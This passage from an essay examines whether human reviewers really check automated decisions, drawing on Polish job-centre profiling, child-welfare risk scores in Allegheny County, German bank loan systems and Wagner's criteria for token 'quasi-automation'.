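In 2014, Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people into three categories. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered the answers, and a computer calculated a score from them. The category determined what help the job centre could offer, and people in the third category could get very little. The counsellor had the authority to change the category.

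Counsellors changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the categories that a computer had assigned to unemployed people, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The counsellors said that they lacked time, worried about how their supervisors would react, or believed that the computer was objective. These explanations suggest that some wouldn't have changed a category even if they had doubted it, though a low override rate could also mean that the categories were right.

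The official count might also miss some disagreements, because a counsellor who knew the questions could change the category by recording an answer differently before the computer calculated the score. For example, if a woman said she could "perhaps" travel to another town for work, the counsellor might enter yes. This would give the jobseeker some influence over the result without producing an override.

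Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against part of the scheme in 2018 because a ministerial regulation, instead of an act of parliament, set out what data the job centres could collect. The government ended the profiling in 2019. The ruling was about the legal basis for collecting the data, so the counsellors' reluctance to disagree was not the reason the profiling ended.

Wagner describes another reason why staff may follow an algorithm even when the rules let them ignore it. Border police use search results to test and adjust the algorithm. An officer who lets a flagged passenger go because she looks harmless leaves the police without a result, so they want officers to search everyone the algorithm flags. Wagner bases this partly on conversations with people who know the field, and gives no count of how often officers decline to search. A search shows whether the suspicion was right,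 but innocent passengers are cleared only after being searched.

Fear of blame can also lead staff to confirm automated decisions. Wagner points out that police officers are personally liable for mistakes, while no comparable rules make the software's developers liable. A counsellor or officer who follows the program can say she did what it recommended, but if she overrides it and is wrong, the mistake is hers alone. Wagner contrasts this with European aviation rules, which call for a "just culture" where front-line staff aren't punished for honest mistakes that are reasonable given their training and experience.

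He proposes seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation: the operator's time, qualifications, legal liability, support, access to information, authority, and whether the operator has to adapt to the system or the system serves the operator. He would apply the rules for fully automated decisions whenever the human only rubber-stamps the system's output. A company would then gain no legal advantage from a token reviewer, and might give its reviewers more time and training to show that they had a real role in the decision.

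Wagner doesn't say how many seconds of review are too few, or how to weigh one criterion against another. He also expects a human with real authority to disagree with the machine regularly. A set rate of disagreement would be a poor target for an agency. If a program is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who has to reject 5% of its outputs will reject at least four correct ones for every wrong one. An inspector could learn more by inserting known mistakes and counting how many the reviewers catch.

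### Staff who noticed that the score was wrong

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child welfare screeners who passed a similar test by accident. The screeners worked in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a program scores calls about possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 by estimated risk to the child. Screeners use the score when deciding whether to send someone to investigate.

A technical fault fed wrong data into the program for some calls, so the screeners saw scores that were too high or too low. The researchers later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with the ones on the screen. They found that screeners were less likely to follow a wrong score, which they could not have learned from the override rate alone.

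The screeners clearly weren't just confirming whatever score appeared on the screen, though they still followed some of the wrong ones. That doesn't show they were right about each child, because the corrected score is only an estimate and a family with a high score may be safe.

Differences between their work and that of the Cigna doctors probably explain much of this. Screeners heard the caller's account and could look up the family's history in the county's records, where they could see a previous investigation that the program had missed. Their job was to make a judgment using the score as one piece of information, so they had reason to look at the rest.

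The family still had little chance to influence the decision. A screener usually speaks to whoever made the report, such as a teacher or a neighbour, and the parents may not know about the call until an investigator arrives. The screeners could correct errors without hearing from the parents.

Bank customers sometimes have more contact. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied how German banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a discussion with 13 experts and then interviewed 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' programs show a green light if staff should generally approve the loan, a red light if they should reject it and a yellow light if the result is unclear. Applications with a yellow light go to a risk analyst, who considers more criteria and can decide largely independently of the program.

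Front-desk staff can also bypass the program. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment ten months before his pension was due to start. The payment would easily cover the gap, but the program recorded him as having no income and would have refused him a loan every time. An employee could see that he was able to repay it. In another case, the program had no suitable way to record the income of parents on parental leave, so an employee processed their home loan manually. These customers influenced the outcome by telling staff a relevant fact that couldn't be entered in the form.

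Discretion could also hurt customers. One adviser said that colleagues sometimes turned down a business customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. A financial researcher described a bank that would refuse a loan if an employee had a bad gut feeling, even when everything looked good on paper.

The yellow light is a sensible way to use a limited number of analysts, but it flags only the cases in which the program's result is uncertain. If the program attributes a namesake's debts to our loan applicant, it may show red instead of yellow. He would then depend on a front-desk employee who was willing to listen. An online applicant may have no such employee and no free-text box to explain the mistake. Züger and colleagues worry that with more automation, the applicant could become the only person left who can enter the right information.

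Some staff overestimated the programs and called them AI, although managers explained that the programs followed fairly simple rules the bank had set. People may be more hesitant to contradict a program if they think it has learned from millions of cases than if they know it only checks whether a box contains a salary.

Züger and colleagues didn't measure how often staff overrode a red light, or whether they were right to. People who work for lenders also have reason to stress how much their judgment matters. The study is good evidence that banks allow exceptions, but not that a typical refused applicant gets one.

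### Which working conditions seem to matter

The conditions are easier to compare side by side. Michigan is missing from this table because we know too little about what its staff did:

| Reviewers | Information besides the output | Freedom to disagree | Contact with the person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's risk team | Required by protocol, but Uber didn't prove they used it | Either employee could withhold agreement | An interview with one driver; none shown for the other three |
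| Cigna's doctors | Patient records, which former employees said they didn't open | In principle | None |
| Polish counsellors | The jobseeker's answers | Yes, but some feared their supervisors | An interview with each jobseeker |
| Allegheny screeners | The caller's account and county records | Yes, with approval for the highest scores | Usually none |
| German bank staff | Documents, conversations and, for analysts, extra criteria | Yes, in special cases | Often at the front desk, seldom online |

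Staff seem to need enough time to review a decision properly, but time alone doesn't seem to be enough. A doctor with 1.2 seconds can't use a patient's records, whatever authority she has. Polish counsellors learned a good deal about people by interviewing them, but still almost never changed the assigned category.

Reviewers can correct errors without contact with the person affected if they have another good source of information. The Allegheny screeners rarely spoke to the parents and often recognised a wrong score, while the Polish counsellors met every jobseeker and hardly ever disagreed with the computer. But parents, drivers and borrowers can't influence a decision unless they can tell the reviewer something. The reviewer also has to be willing to act on it, and the fourth Uber driver lost the account even after getting an interview.

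The evidence on how targets affect reviewers is weaker, because none of these studies compared reviewers who had different targets but otherwise did the same job. Züger and colleagues suggest that a loan officer will be more cautious if her bonus depends on accurate forecasts than if it depends on how much she lends. Border police want searches that test their algorithm, and an insurer saves money on each denial that nobody appeals. These incentives probably affect how readily reviewers disagree with automated decisions.

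The systems differ in so many other ways that we can't say which condition made the difference. Screening a call about a child is more serious than checking a bill for a blood test, and a screener might take more care for that reason alone. An agency could separate the causes by giving some reviewers more time and others access to more records, while keeping the program and the type of case the same.

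### Which systems come to light

Journalists and courts look into systems that have harmed people, so token review is probably more common in the published cases than in offices generally. Suppose that 20 of 100 organisations run token reviews and the other 80 run decent ones. If journalists and courts report on half of the token reviews but only one in 40 of the decent ones, the published cases will include ten token reviews and two decent ones. Token reviews would then make up five sixths of the published cases, although only a fifth of the organisations run them.

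These numbers are invented. The bias could also partly run the other way, because people who don't know that a program was involved can't complain about it, and an organisation with something to hide is unlikely to invite researchers. Cigna's figures became public because someone leaked documents, and the Uber drivers needed a union and a campaign group to get theirs. Allegheny County, by contrast, let researchers study its records, and the German lenders let their staff be interviewed. Organisations that cooperate may be more confident in their reviewers than most.

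The published cases are therefore good evidence of how built-in review can fail and what reviewers can do in better conditions, but not of how often either happens. To estimate that, a regulator would have to choose organisations at random, before anyone had complained, and check how long their reviewers spend on each case, what they look at and which outputs they change.
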